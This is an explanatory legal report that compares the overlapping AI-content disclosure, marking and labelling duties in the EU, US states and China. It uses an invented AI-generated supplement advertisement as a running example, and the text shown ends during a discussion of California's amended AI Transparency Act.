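# Overlapping and Conflicting Transparency Duties for AI-Generated Content in the EU, the United States and China

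## Why does one piece of AI content fall under several disclosure laws?

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to reveal, to people or to software, that content or a conversation comes from artificial intelligence. China has had general disclosure rules for AI-made text, images, sound and video since September 2025. In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, began to apply on 2 August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same day. Some older or narrower laws on online platforms, broadcasting, advertising and consumer deception also contain disclosure duties. Regulatory stacking occurs when duties from different laws apply to the same AI output at the same time.

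In an invented example, a food supplement brand hires a Paris agency to make a 30-second advertisement. Without filming anyone, the agency describes what it wants to a video generator made by a company in California. The generator produces footage of a photorealistic woman of about fifty who holds up a bottle of capsules and talks about how well she now sleeps. She is fictional and not a copy of any real person. The agency's editor adds music, a price and the brand's logo. A French television channel broadcasts the advertisement, and the agency uploads it to a global video platform, where people across the EU, in California and in New York see it. China blocks the large Western video platforms, so the brand's distributor there posts the same file on a Chinese video app. The brand approved the script but let the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

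### From the generator to the screen

Several laws apply to the same 30-second film mainly because control of it passes from one party to another as it is generated, published, distributed and viewed. Legislators have written rules for each party separately, at different times and for different reasons.

Under the AI Act, the Californian company is a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Only the provider can build a signal into every film as it is generated, so both the EU and California place that duty on the provider. But the provider cannot know what the customer will do with the film. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate this division of duties with a Christmas card. The provider must mark the deepfakes on the card, while the person who made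 it for the family does not have to label it, because purely personal use falls outside the duties on users.

The agency, by contrast, knows that it is publishing an advertisement and that viewers will take the presenter for a satisfied customer. It is a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, and the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes. The presenter does not have to be a real person, because the European Commission reads the deepfake rule as covering people who could plausibly exist, including realistic AI avatars. The agency also cannot easily claim the lighter treatment that the Act gives to evidently creative works, since the Commission's examples of what falls outside it include a teleshopping-style video in which simulated people promote a product. The brand is not a deployer, because it only commissioned the film,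 but that would be much harder to maintain if it had insisted on an AI presenter.

Advertising law also applies to the same act of publication. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) announced SB 1050, a statute that requires clear disclosure when advertisements use AI-generated performers. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *Californie / Loi : les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026), from the trade publication Satellifacts. New York has its own law on such performers. California and the EU can both require a notice on the same presenter, for partly different reasons. SB 1050 is partly a labour measure, meant to protect people who work in the creative industry, whereas the AI Act's duties are meant to prevent deception, impersonation and fraud.

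The television channel and the platforms are not deployers under the AI Act as long as they only pass on what others have made, and the Commission merely encourages them to keep marks and labels intact. Other laws also apply to platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video as one way very large online platforms can reduce the risks they create, whether the deception was made with AI or an ordinary editing program. From January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data and show it to users. China's rules apply to both the platform and the person who uploads the content.

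Viewers have no duties under these laws, but their location helps determine which ones apply. In the EU, each viewer must receive the disclosure no later than when they first see the film. If someone turns on the television ten seconds into the film and misses a label shown only at the start, the European Commission expects the deployer to repeat the label where possible.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes labelling as a practice that distributes responsibility among AI providers, deployers, platforms, uploaders and recipients. One company can have several of these roles. A platform that offers its own video generator is both a provider and a distributor, and it is also a deployer if it uses the generator to make its own marketing clips.

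### Four kinds of disclosure

The duties also differ in what they require someone to disclose, and to whom. One is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Under the AI Act, if the generator takes its instructions through a chat, its maker must make sure the agency's staff know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This notice applies only to the conversation, not to the resulting film.

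Marking puts a machine-readable signal in or on the film. Generators on the EU market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture. The remaining duty is to offer a detection tool that lets the public check whether a file carries a mark.

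Providing one kind of disclosure rarely removes the duty to provide another. A deployer in the EU must label a deepfake even if the provider has marked it, because viewers should not need a tool to learn what they are looking at. A provider that marks its output must also supply a way to read the marks. California's AI Transparency Act now requires only marks and tools. An amendment of 30 September 2026, SB 1000, removed its requirement that generators offer users an optional visible label, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A different Californian statute, the one on synthetic performers, would therefore have to require the visible notice on the supplement advertisement.

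### How marks work and how they get lost

The simplest mark is metadata, which is information stored in the same file as the picture but not part of the picture itself, such as the time and camera model in a phone photograph. Provenance metadata records which tool made or changed the file. The main open standard for it is C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. The generator records what it is and when it made the film, adds a hash (a short code that changes if anything in the film changes), and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Software that later opens the film recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the film or the record, the check fails.

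This protects against forgery but hardly at all against loss. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, drawing on the coalition's own explainer, reports that C2PA makes tampering evident but cannot make the metadata unremovable. A video that has lost its record looks like any ordinary video. People lose the record without meaning to, because most of what they do with a video produces a new file. When the Paris editor exports the finished advertisement, the record stays behind in the old file unless the editing program supports the standard. The platform then re-encodes the upload in several resolutions and may drop the record too. A viewer who records the screen copies only picture and sound. Television viewers never receive a file, so a label is the only disclosure that can work for them.

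A watermark avoids this because it is part of the content itself. The generator shifts many pixel values or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, following a hidden pattern, and a detector that knows the pattern tests whether it is present more strongly than chance would explain. Since the pattern runs through the whole film, enough of it may survive compression or cropping to be detected. The analysis *SB 1000* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that screenshots, file compression and image editors strip watermarks relatively easily. That is true of weak watermarks, and screenshots also strip metadata, but the claim is too broad for the better invisible watermarks, which are designed to survive these operations and do so with uneven success.

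The committee's other worry is harder to answer. Someone can feed a genuine video into a generator and get it back unchanged except for the AI mark, so authentic footage of a politician would test as synthetic. Engineering a better mark does not help, because the mark is already working as designed.

A provider can also keep a fingerprint, a compact summary of each film it generates, in a database and compare suspicious copies against it. Nobody can strip the fingerprint from the film because it isn't stored there, but the method works only while the provider maintains the database and lets others query it. If the signed record is missing, a surviving watermark or a fingerprint match can lead back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. Sekwenz reports that a March 2026 draft of the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content generally asked providers for both signed metadata and an invisible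 watermark, with fingerprinting optional.

Some detection software guesses from statistical traces whether a film looks synthetic. It can judge any file, marked or not, but it flags some real files and misses some synthetic ones. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in the California Business and Professions Code, requires providers to offer a much narrower tool, which lets a user upload a file or paste a link to find out whether the provider's own system made or altered the content. A journalist who suspects the supplement advertisement would have to try one company's tool after another, and a negative answer would mean only that the tool had found no mark from its own maker. The European Commission wants providers to move to shared, publicly available detection standards and accepts a company's own tool only until such standards exist. Detection is weakest for text. California's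 marking duty leaves text out, and according to the committee's analysis, it is unclear how anyone should watermark it.

Lawmakers have begun to treat the removal of watermarks as a problem in itself. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting a digital watermark among the measures signed on 30 September.

### How the laws apply across borders

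None of the three jurisdictions limits its rules to companies at home, and each ties them to something different.

| Rule | What brings someone under it | In the advertisement case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers | System on the EU market, or output used in the EU | The generator's maker, which sells to a Paris agency |
| AI Act, deployers | Location in the EU, or output used there | The agency, by its location alone |
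| California AI Transparency Act, providers | System publicly accessible in California | The generator's maker |
| California SB 1050 | Advertisement shown in California | The film, from January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Service offered to the public in mainland China | Not the generator, if its maker does not offer it there |

Read literally, the EU test would cover almost all AI output in the world, since almost anything can end up being seen in the EU. Paragraphs 10 and 13 of the European Commission's Guidelines are meant to narrow this reach. A foreign provider that has not put its system on the EU market is not bound merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use, although the authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant. A foreign deployer is bound if it foresees that the content will spread in the EU, and posting a deepfake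 on the globally accessible internet is enough. An agency in Los Angeles is therefore covered if it puts the advertisement on an open website. It is not covered if it delivers the film only to cinemas in Oregon and somebody records it there and uploads it in Lisbon. Cases like the Oregon one will be rarer, since most advertising now appears online. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

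California's marking duty applies to content from generators that are "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state", and the statute does not limit the duty to content made or seen in California. Read literally, it requires a film that a Paris agency makes for French television to carry the Californian mark if Californians can use the same generator. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the duty that far. Until September 2026 the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 abolished that threshold, so a small foreign start-up with a public website can now be a covered provider. California's advertising law instead covers advertisements shown in the state, wherever their makers and tools are, according to *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* from the legal news service Law360.

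China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public there. They cover foreign services that serve Chinese users, and the regulator can have those services blocked. The Californian company can therefore avoid the Measures by not offering its service to the public in China. Its film is still subject to Chinese rules once the distributor uploads it to a Chinese video app, because the app is a service offered to the public in China and the rules for the app apply to the file.

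### Duties that differ and duties that clash

One film can fall under several laws without serious difficulty. Suppose country A requires an AI label that covers at least a twentieth of the screen, while country B accepts any size but requires the label to be visible throughout the film. A label that covers a twentieth of the screen throughout the film satisfies both. Duties like these are divergent, meaning that they differ but a publisher can meet them all, for instance by following the strictest requirement on each point. This takes some effort and makes the film look slightly worse.

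Now suppose that B also requires the final five seconds of every supplement advertisement to show only a health warning, and that A now requires its label for the full 30 seconds too. These duties are contradictory because no version of the film can obey both. The agency can still cut a separate version for each country. That solves the problem on national television, but on a global platform it works only if the agency can control which viewers get which version.

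Much of what companies call conflict is milder than this. If A requires a label and B exempts the same film, the agency can label it everywhere without breaking any law. The two laws contradict each other only if B forbids the label or something the label must contain.

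## How do the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and audiovisual rules fit together in the EU?

Three EU laws can apply to the supplement advertisement at once. The AI Act binds the company that makes the video generator and the agency that uses it. The Digital Services Act binds the platform that shows the advertisement online. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's framework for television, streaming and video platforms, binds the French channel and places lighter duties on the platform. The overlap is deliberate, as Article 50(6) of the AI Act leaves other transparency duties in EU and national law untouched. An agency that complies with Article 50 therefore still has to check those other duties.

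### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | Who owes it | Duty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Obvious cases; authorised crime-fighting, unless the public uses the system to report crimes |
| 2 | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and make them detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised crime-fighting |
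| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Crime-fighting that the law permits |
| 4, first part | Deployer | Label deepfakes | Authorised crime-fighting; a lighter form for evident art, satire and fiction |
| 4, second part | Deployer | Label text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Authorised crime-fighting; human review plus editorial responsibility |

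Paragraph 5 requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet the EU's accessibility laws where these apply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred the marking duty in paragraph 2 to 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market when Article 50 began to apply on 2 August. That grace period has now ended, and it applied only to marking, so a chatbot that could also make pictures had to identify itself to users from August, even while its pictures went unmarked. Images, sound and video from before 2 August do not need to be marked or labelled retroactively. For text, the duty depends on the publication date, so a policy article that a system wrote in July needs a label if a website first published it in September without review.

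Under paragraph 1, a provider can leave out the notice in a conversation only if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, a standard borrowed from EU consumer law, that the exchange is artificial. The European Commission accepts this exception only where almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, while a robotic pet that closely imitates a living animal does not. Providers cannot meet the duty through a sentence in the terms of use or by calling the software an "assistant". An AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks such as bookings or purchases, must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the supplement brand uses an agent to negotiate with pharmacists by email, each pharmacist should learn both facts from the first message. The crime-fighting exception can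 cover an undercover AI agent, but a chatbot through which citizens report burglaries must identify itself.

Under paragraph 2, it is hard to decide where editing ends and generation begins. The Commission treats spelling correction, noise reduction, the blurring of faces and the colouring of black-and-white film as exempt. Summaries, face replacement, and the insertion or removal of people in ways that change the meaning all need a mark. The paragraph doesn't cover source code, very short texts such as captions, or messages that pass only between machines. It also doesn't cover drafts inside a closed production workflow, including one for advertising, where only the final output needs a mark. This exemption probably helps less than it seems to, because the maker of a general-purpose video generator can't tell the Paris agency's drafts from the finished film and so will have to mark both.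 Releasing a system under an open-source licence brings no exemption, but a developer who publishes only a component or a model, and not a working system, has no duties under Article 50.

The Commission lists machine translation among the standard edits that need no mark. Its passage on published text gives a translated article as an example of text that needs no label because a human has reviewed it. An unreviewed machine translation of a news story therefore seems to need a label but not a mark.

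Paragraph 3 adds a notice about systems that observe people. If a pharmacy plays the advertisement on a display that estimates the age of passers-by from their faces, the pharmacy must tell them that it does this, whatever the display is showing.

### What counts as a deepfake

Most of the argument over paragraph 4 is about the definition of a deepfake. A deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video made or altered by AI that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The European Commission breaks this into four conditions, all of which must hold: appreciable resemblance, an existing subject, a subject of one of the listed kinds, and a false appearance of authenticity or truth.

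The Commission reads the second condition very broadly, accepting any subject that could plausibly exist or have existed, such as the woman in the supplement film. This excludes physically or biologically impossible subjects, such as dragons, elephants driving cars, or a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The rule's purpose supports this reading, since an invented doctor who recommends a pill can mislead patients as thoroughly as a clone of a real one. However, legislators wrote "existing", and on the Commission's reading the word does little except exclude fantasy. Courts also have reason to read the rule narrowly because breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Until the Court of Justice rules, an advertiser who leaves a fictional presenter unlabelled is relying on the Commission's reading being wrong.

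The fourth condition covers two kinds of falsehood. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, for instance whether a real person actually spoke, while truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. A product image can fail on truthfulness even with no person in it, and the Commission counts an advertising image as a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is. In the supplement film, a photograph of the real bottle in front of an AI-generated bathroom would need no label, but it would need one if the capsules were made to look brighter and fuller than they are.

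Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive. The Commission assesses it objectively and as a whole, in the setting where people will encounter it. A lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on last year's results is a deepfake, even if the company meant well. Cinema audiences expect special effects, so a real actor in front of a generated prairie is not a deepfake, but a fully synthetic or digitally de-aged actor is.

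The audience test is stricter for deepfakes than for chatbots. Under paragraph 1, the provider asks what an average member of the foreseeable audience would notice. For deepfakes, it may be enough that the content would mislead one part of that audience, such as children or elderly people. An agency that advertises sleeping aids on daytime television has to consider older viewers who have never used a video generator. Deployers only have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee from their own distribution channels, so a company that shows a film only in its staff newsletter need not account for an employee leaking it.

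### Art, satire and edited text

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work. The Commission does not treat a work as "evidently" one of these if its nature might be unclear to viewers, or if it is recognisably and exclusively informative or commercial. A work that is both informative and creative needs the ordinary label. A film on a streaming service with a digital replica of a dead actor qualifies for the lighter rule, but realistic AI scenes of the Holocaust shared on social media do not. Advertisements can qualify in particular cases, but only if they make the fiction plain to the viewer.

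Text needs a label only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission defines public interest broadly to include public health and consumer safety. A company's ordinary product descriptions don't need a label unless they make claims about health, safety or sustainability. The web page for the supplement film may therefore need one because of its sentence on better sleep, but a page on a garden chair would not.

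That label is not required if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the text and a human has either reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it. The review must cover the substance and include at least a fact check. A spelling check is not enough, and neither is having an editorial policy. The exception no longer applies if an AI system changes the substance after the editor has approved the text. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility must also be public. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper editor who has checked a synthetic photograph of a flood must still label it if it is a deepfake.

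### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Article 50 does not require anyone to label some widely seen deepfakes. In the Commission's view, the deployer's duty does not cover people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Regular income makes the activity professional, so an influencer who earns a living from it is covered, but a hobbyist whose video gets two million views may not be. The platform hosting the hobbyist's video is not a deployer either, because paragraph 16 of the Guidelines excludes hosts and broadcasters that merely pass on other people's content. Under paragraph 17, a distributor does not become a deployer by labelling someone else's video, which removes one reason a cautious broadcaster might have had for leaving it unlabelled.

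The Digital Services Act covers part of this gap. Its Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including effects on elections and public debate. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks and lists examples. Point (k) on that list covers prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video and giving users an easy way to flag them. Its wording resembles the AI Act's definition of a deepfake but doesn't mention AI, so a face swapped by hand can fall under point (k) but not under the AI Act's Article 50.

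Labelling deepfakes under Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act is one option on a list of measures. A platform breaches Article 35 if its measures as a whole do not deal adequately with the risks it should have found, so leaving one deepfake unlabelled is not in itself a breach. A platform can therefore label election videos strictly and holiday pictures not at all, and a viewer fooled by one video cannot use Article 35 to demand a label on it.

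The two Acts connect in practice through marks and labelling tools. Platforms' software can read the marks that providers embed under Article 50(2), so a platform can label a film even if the uploader did not disclose the use of AI. Article 50 does not oblige the platform to do so. Labelling tools matter more to honest uploaders. Under paragraph 126 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a deployer may meet its duty with the labelling tool that a very large platform provides, so long as the resulting label clearly discloses that AI made or altered the content. The agency can therefore switch on the platform's AI label when it uploads the supplement film, but that label covers the film only on that platform. The same file needs its own label on television or on a website without such a tool, and the agency remains responsible if the platform's label is inadequate.

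A platform with its own built-in generator has duties under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. For AI systems embedded in very large platforms, the European Parliament and Council made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessment, and put the Commission in charge of supervision under both Acts. The Commission can still pursue a breach of Article 50 of the AI Act afterwards.

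Article 26 of the Digital Services Act also requires every online platform that shows advertisements, apart from the smallest, to let each viewer see in real time that the item is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. When the supplement film runs online, the platform must therefore provide the advertising notice and the agency must provide the AI notice. Neither notice can replace the other, but the platform may show them side by side.

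### What the audiovisual directive adds

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive dates from 2010 and was last substantially revised in 2018, before today's video generators. It contains no duty to disclose AI. For the supplement film, it again requires commercial disclosure. Television advertising must be readily recognisable, and broadcasters must separate it from programmes by visual, acoustic or spatial means, which is why a French channel shows a short title sequence before its commercials. Viewers must be told who sponsors a programme. Product placement must be disclosed at the start and end of a programme and after each advertising break.

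Product placement notices are due at almost the same times as deepfake labels under the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for a label at the start of a video, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions. A cookery programme that has an AI-generated host and uses a sponsor's pans would need both notices at nearly the same moments, and the broadcaster can put them in one caption.

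Video platforms have lighter duties under the directive. They must apply its advertising standards to the advertisements they sell themselves. For videos that users upload, they must let the uploader declare commercial content and must pass the declaration on to viewers. Someone uploading the supplement film may therefore see two boxes to tick, one for advertising and one for AI, each based on a different law.

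The directive also affects who may add a label to another company's programme. Member states must protect programmes from being modified, or overlaid for commercial purposes, without the broadcaster's consent. The 2018 recitals exempt warnings and information of general public interest. This exemption should cover an AI notice that a cable operator or television manufacturer places over the picture, but it would be a weak defence if the notice were wrong.

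Because a directive works through national statutes, the French channel follows French law, even for its viewers in Belgium. France may set stricter rules for channels under its jurisdiction, which could include requiring an AI notice. A channel established in Luxembourg would not normally have to follow that requirement. By contrast, the same text of Article 50 applies directly to every deployer in the EU.

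Article 33 of the directive requires the Commission to evaluate it by 19 December 2026 and to propose changes where appropriate. Those changes could include an AI label for audiovisual media. Article 50 of the AI Act already obliges broadcasters to label the deepfakes they make, so the case for a new label rests on deepfakes they receive from others, for which the AI Act encourages labelling but does not require it. Even if the Commission proposed a change this month, Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it and member states would then have to pass national laws, so broadcasters will be working under the present text for some years.

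### National laws and other notices

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has required disclosure of automated posts since November 2020, well before the AI Act. The duty applies to social network accounts that look as if a human being runs them. If a computer program creates and sends the posts automatically, the account holder must say so legibly, beside or before each post. The duty has no public-interest condition and no exception for edited text. If the supplement brand ran fifty accounts posing as satisfied customers, each automated post would need the German notice, whatever its topic.

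The treaty also requires social networks to make sure that such posts carry the notice, but this duty is easier to challenge in court. In November 2023, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought over an Austrian law, the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot impose general obligations on online services established in another member state. All three companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. A German company that runs the fifty accounts cannot use the same argument.

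Italy's AI law of September 2025 requires lawyers, accountants and other professionals to give clients clear and simple information about the AI systems they use. The Commission says a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client is not covered by the text rule in Article 50 of the AI Act, because the advice is not published. Italian law firms must therefore tell clients something that EU law doesn't require them to disclose.

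Three other EU laws can add a notice to the same content:

- **Political advertising.** Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has required a label on each political advertisement that identifies it as one and names the sponsor, along with any election it concerns and any use of targeting. A campaign video with a cloned voice needs that label as well as the deepfake label.
- **Media freedom.** Under the European Media Freedom Act, a news organisation that wants protection against sudden removal of its content by very large platforms must make certain declarations to them. One is that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The declaration goes to the platform, so it informs readers only indirectly.
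- **Consumer protection.** If someone buys a subscription to an AI companion or coaching service, the fact that AI provides the service may be a main characteristic that the seller must disclose before the contract. As the European Commission points out, this holds even where the AI is so obvious that Article 50(1) requires no notice.

Labelled content must also comply with consumer law, because Article 50 requires disclosure of the content's origin but does not authorise its publication. EU rules on unfair commercial practices ban false consumer endorsements. If viewers would take the woman in the supplement film for a real customer, an "AI" label in the corner does not necessarily make her testimonial lawful.

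### The Code of Practice

Article 50 states duties in general terms, and since June 2026 a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), has supplied the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which has one part for providers and another for deployers. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have assessed it as adequate.

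Providers who sign agree to mark most content in two layers, because no single technique yet makes marks as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as the Act requires. The first layer is signed provenance metadata, wherever the file format can hold it, and the second is an imperceptible watermark. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long (roughly 150 English words). A closed device such as a car's navigation system may use a single layer if its output cannot leave the device. As in the March draft, fingerprints and logs are optional and do not suffice alone. Signatories must also keep recognisable metadata on files that users feed into their systems, and they may not offer tools meant to defeat the marks.

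The marks and their detectors must together withstand ordinary handling, as far as this is technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues list compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, printing and rescanning, and filming a screen with a camera. Providers must also test against deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content, which could make a genuine video test as synthetic. The Code sets no passing threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each provider measures itself against internal ones, so two signatories can both report success with watermarks of very different strength.

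Detection must be free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but may never charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or authorities. The provider must delete an uploaded file immediately after the check and let the user download a signed record of the result. Access to text watermark detectors may be limited to verified experts, since the results can be misleading.

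By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together, which should help the journalist who would otherwise try one company's tool after another. They can choose among several methods:

- a common interface that routes a query to the right detector;
- a public signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use;
- a detector that several providers share;
- any other solution that achieves comparable results.

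A single search will cover every signatory only if these methods connect well enough, and the Code leaves that to the companies and future standards.

The deployers' part is mostly about the label, whose main element must be the capital letters "AI" unless national language law rules out English. French law requires French in advertising, so the Paris agency's label may have to read "IA". The EU offers free icons in three versions: one with "AI" and the word "generated", one with "AI" and the word "modified", and a basic one to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. The icons are optional, and deployers can use an equivalent label that meets the same specifications. In user tests across several member states, all the designs were easy to notice, but those with an explicit word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

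Viewers must be able to see the label without clicking or paying sustained attention, and it should be in the content itself or appear to be. The suggested place on a screen is the top right corner. An audio-only deepfake must open with a short spoken notice in the language of the content or in English. For the 30-second film, the simplest option is to keep the icon in the corner throughout, so that people who start watching late also see it.

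For artistic works, the icon can instead appear in a description beside the video, in an exhibition leaflet or on a cinema ticket. Bontcheva and colleagues also mention end credits, but this is hard to reconcile with their condition that the disclosure come no later than first exposure, so opening credits would be safer for a film-maker.

Signing the Code gives a company less certainty than the European Commission (2026) suggests when it promises signatories "a streamlined, predictable and legally certain pathway" to showing compliance. Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Parliament and Council note that such codes grant no presumption of conformity, so a signatory cannot simply point to the Code and leave the authority to prove otherwise. Signatories do benefit in how they are supervised. Authorities will concentrate on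 whether they have carried out the Code's measures, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark for non-signatories too, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

In the Guidelines, the Commission still mentions its power to impose binding common rules if a code proves inadequate. This is now out of date, because the recitals of the July amendments to the AI Act provide for removing that power, on the ground that codes have too little legal effect to need an implementing act.

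By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed. Of these, 103 signed the providers' part and 219 the deployers' part, including 56 that signed both. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs and the avatar maker Synthesia among the providers. Together they cover much of the chatbot market and a good part of the image-generation market. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, TikTok and Grok's maker, xAI, are not on the providers' list. They must still apply the same marks under Article 50 and will have to show that their own methods comply.

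The list of deployers is longer, but its signatories are less prominent. It includes Lufthansa, Bulgari, the advertising group Dentsu, several offices of the agency McCann in south-eastern Europe and many small consultancies. Google and Meta signed only as providers, although both run large platforms and surely make marketing material with AI. A few Lithuanian and Greek news publishers have joined, but no national public broadcaster has. Broadcasters have less to gain from signing where text is concerned, because the Code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. They don't have that option for synthetic pictures and voices, and a broadcaster that hasn't signed the Code has to devise and defend its own label.

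## What must be disclosed under US state laws?

The United States has no general disclosure duty like Article 50 of the AI Act. Congress has not passed one, and the states that have acted require disclosure only in particular situations: when a generator produces a picture, an advertisement features a synthetic person, a chatbot starts talking to someone, or a fake candidate appears online before an election. The supplement advertisement meets two of these conditions, because a generator made it and its presenter is synthetic.

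California's AI Transparency Act has the widest reach. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853, and rewrote much of it in September 2026 with SB 1000. Many published summaries therefore describe rules that no longer apply.

### When California's Act began, and for whom

Published accounts disagree about the start date mainly because the Act has several. SB 942 originally set 1 January 2026 for generators. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved that to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 and for camera makers from 1 January 2028. The National Law Review describes the August date as an attempt to match the EU's timetable. Accounts that give 2027 are usually describing the platforms' duties. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, gives a date one day too early in *California's Landmark AI Transparency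 Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

California's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) set a threshold of a million monthly users, which was in force for 59 days before SB 1000 removed it.

According to the Senate's floor analysis, which CalMatters (2026) publishes beside the statute's text, legislators did this to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker added that provenance standards cost little compared with developing a model. This is truer of a large company than of a student who adapts an open image model over a weekend and puts it on a website. The student now has to mark the model's output and provide a tool that reads the marks, although SB 1000 lets her send users to someone else's tool if it can read them. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, but the earlier version required only what was "technically feasible and reasonable", and without "reasonable"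 it will be harder to plead expense.

The Act still has two exemptions. The first covers products that offer only video games their users did not generate. SB 1000 removed television, streaming, films and other interactive experiences from this exemption. The second suspends the Act until 2029 for systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities. A provider that falsely claims the second exemption risks a penalty of $50,000 a day, ten times the ordinary amount.

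### What the hidden disclosure must contain

The Act calls the mark a latent disclosure. It must convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date of creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

A journalist who reads the mark on the supplement film would learn whose generator made the film and when. The mark need not name the agency or the brand.

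SB 942 required the hidden disclosure only in content that a system had created. SB 1000 extends it to altered content, except where the alteration is minor. The only changes that count as minor are adjustments to brightness, contrast, colour or saturation, sharpening, resizing, scaling, cropping, file conversion and noise removal. Removing a person from a photograph is not on the list, so the edited photograph needs the disclosure. A new field in the disclosure records whether content was created or altered, which partly addresses the Assembly committee's concern about genuine footage that someone passes through a generator. A politician's real speech should be marked as altered, or left unmarked if the changes were minor. Viewers still can't tell from the disclosure how much has changed.

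The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", and it must comply or work with widely recognised standards. Signed C2PA metadata meets the second condition but hardly meets the first, because taking a screenshot removes it. A company's private watermark may be hard to remove but not work with those standards. A provider trying to meet both conditions will probably use both techniques, unless it can show that one of them is not technically feasible.

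Morgan Lewis (2026) describes the August version as already requiring consistency with widely accepted industry standards. Becker therefore overstated the problem in arguing that SB 942 left a gap because it did not require generators to use standard formats, while AB 853 made platforms look only for those formats. The new wording is still tighter, because a mark can be loosely consistent with a standard but unreadable to a platform's software.

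The marking duty does not cover text, but the definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write it. Read literally, SB 1000 therefore makes the developer of a text-only chatbot a covered provider, which must offer a free tool for checking pictures, video and sound that its system cannot produce. A prosecutor is unlikely to enforce this, but the million-user threshold used to limit such oddities to a few large companies.

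The "AI detection tool" is now called a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate, but the change to the tool itself is smaller than the new name suggests. Other software must be able to use it without going through the provider's website. Providers may now restrict access to prevent malicious use, such as testing ways to defeat the mark. The tool may reveal personal information only if the person concerned expressly agreed to include it, after being warned that it cannot be recalled from copies already in circulation. An illustrator might agree to this to get credit for her work.

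### Why California dropped the visible option

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* preserves the wording on visible disclosure that SB 1000 deleted. The disclosure had to identify the content as AI-generated, be clear and conspicuous, and be very hard to remove, but users could decline it. Any lawsuit under way at the time of the deletion must end if the conduct at issue no longer breaches the Act.

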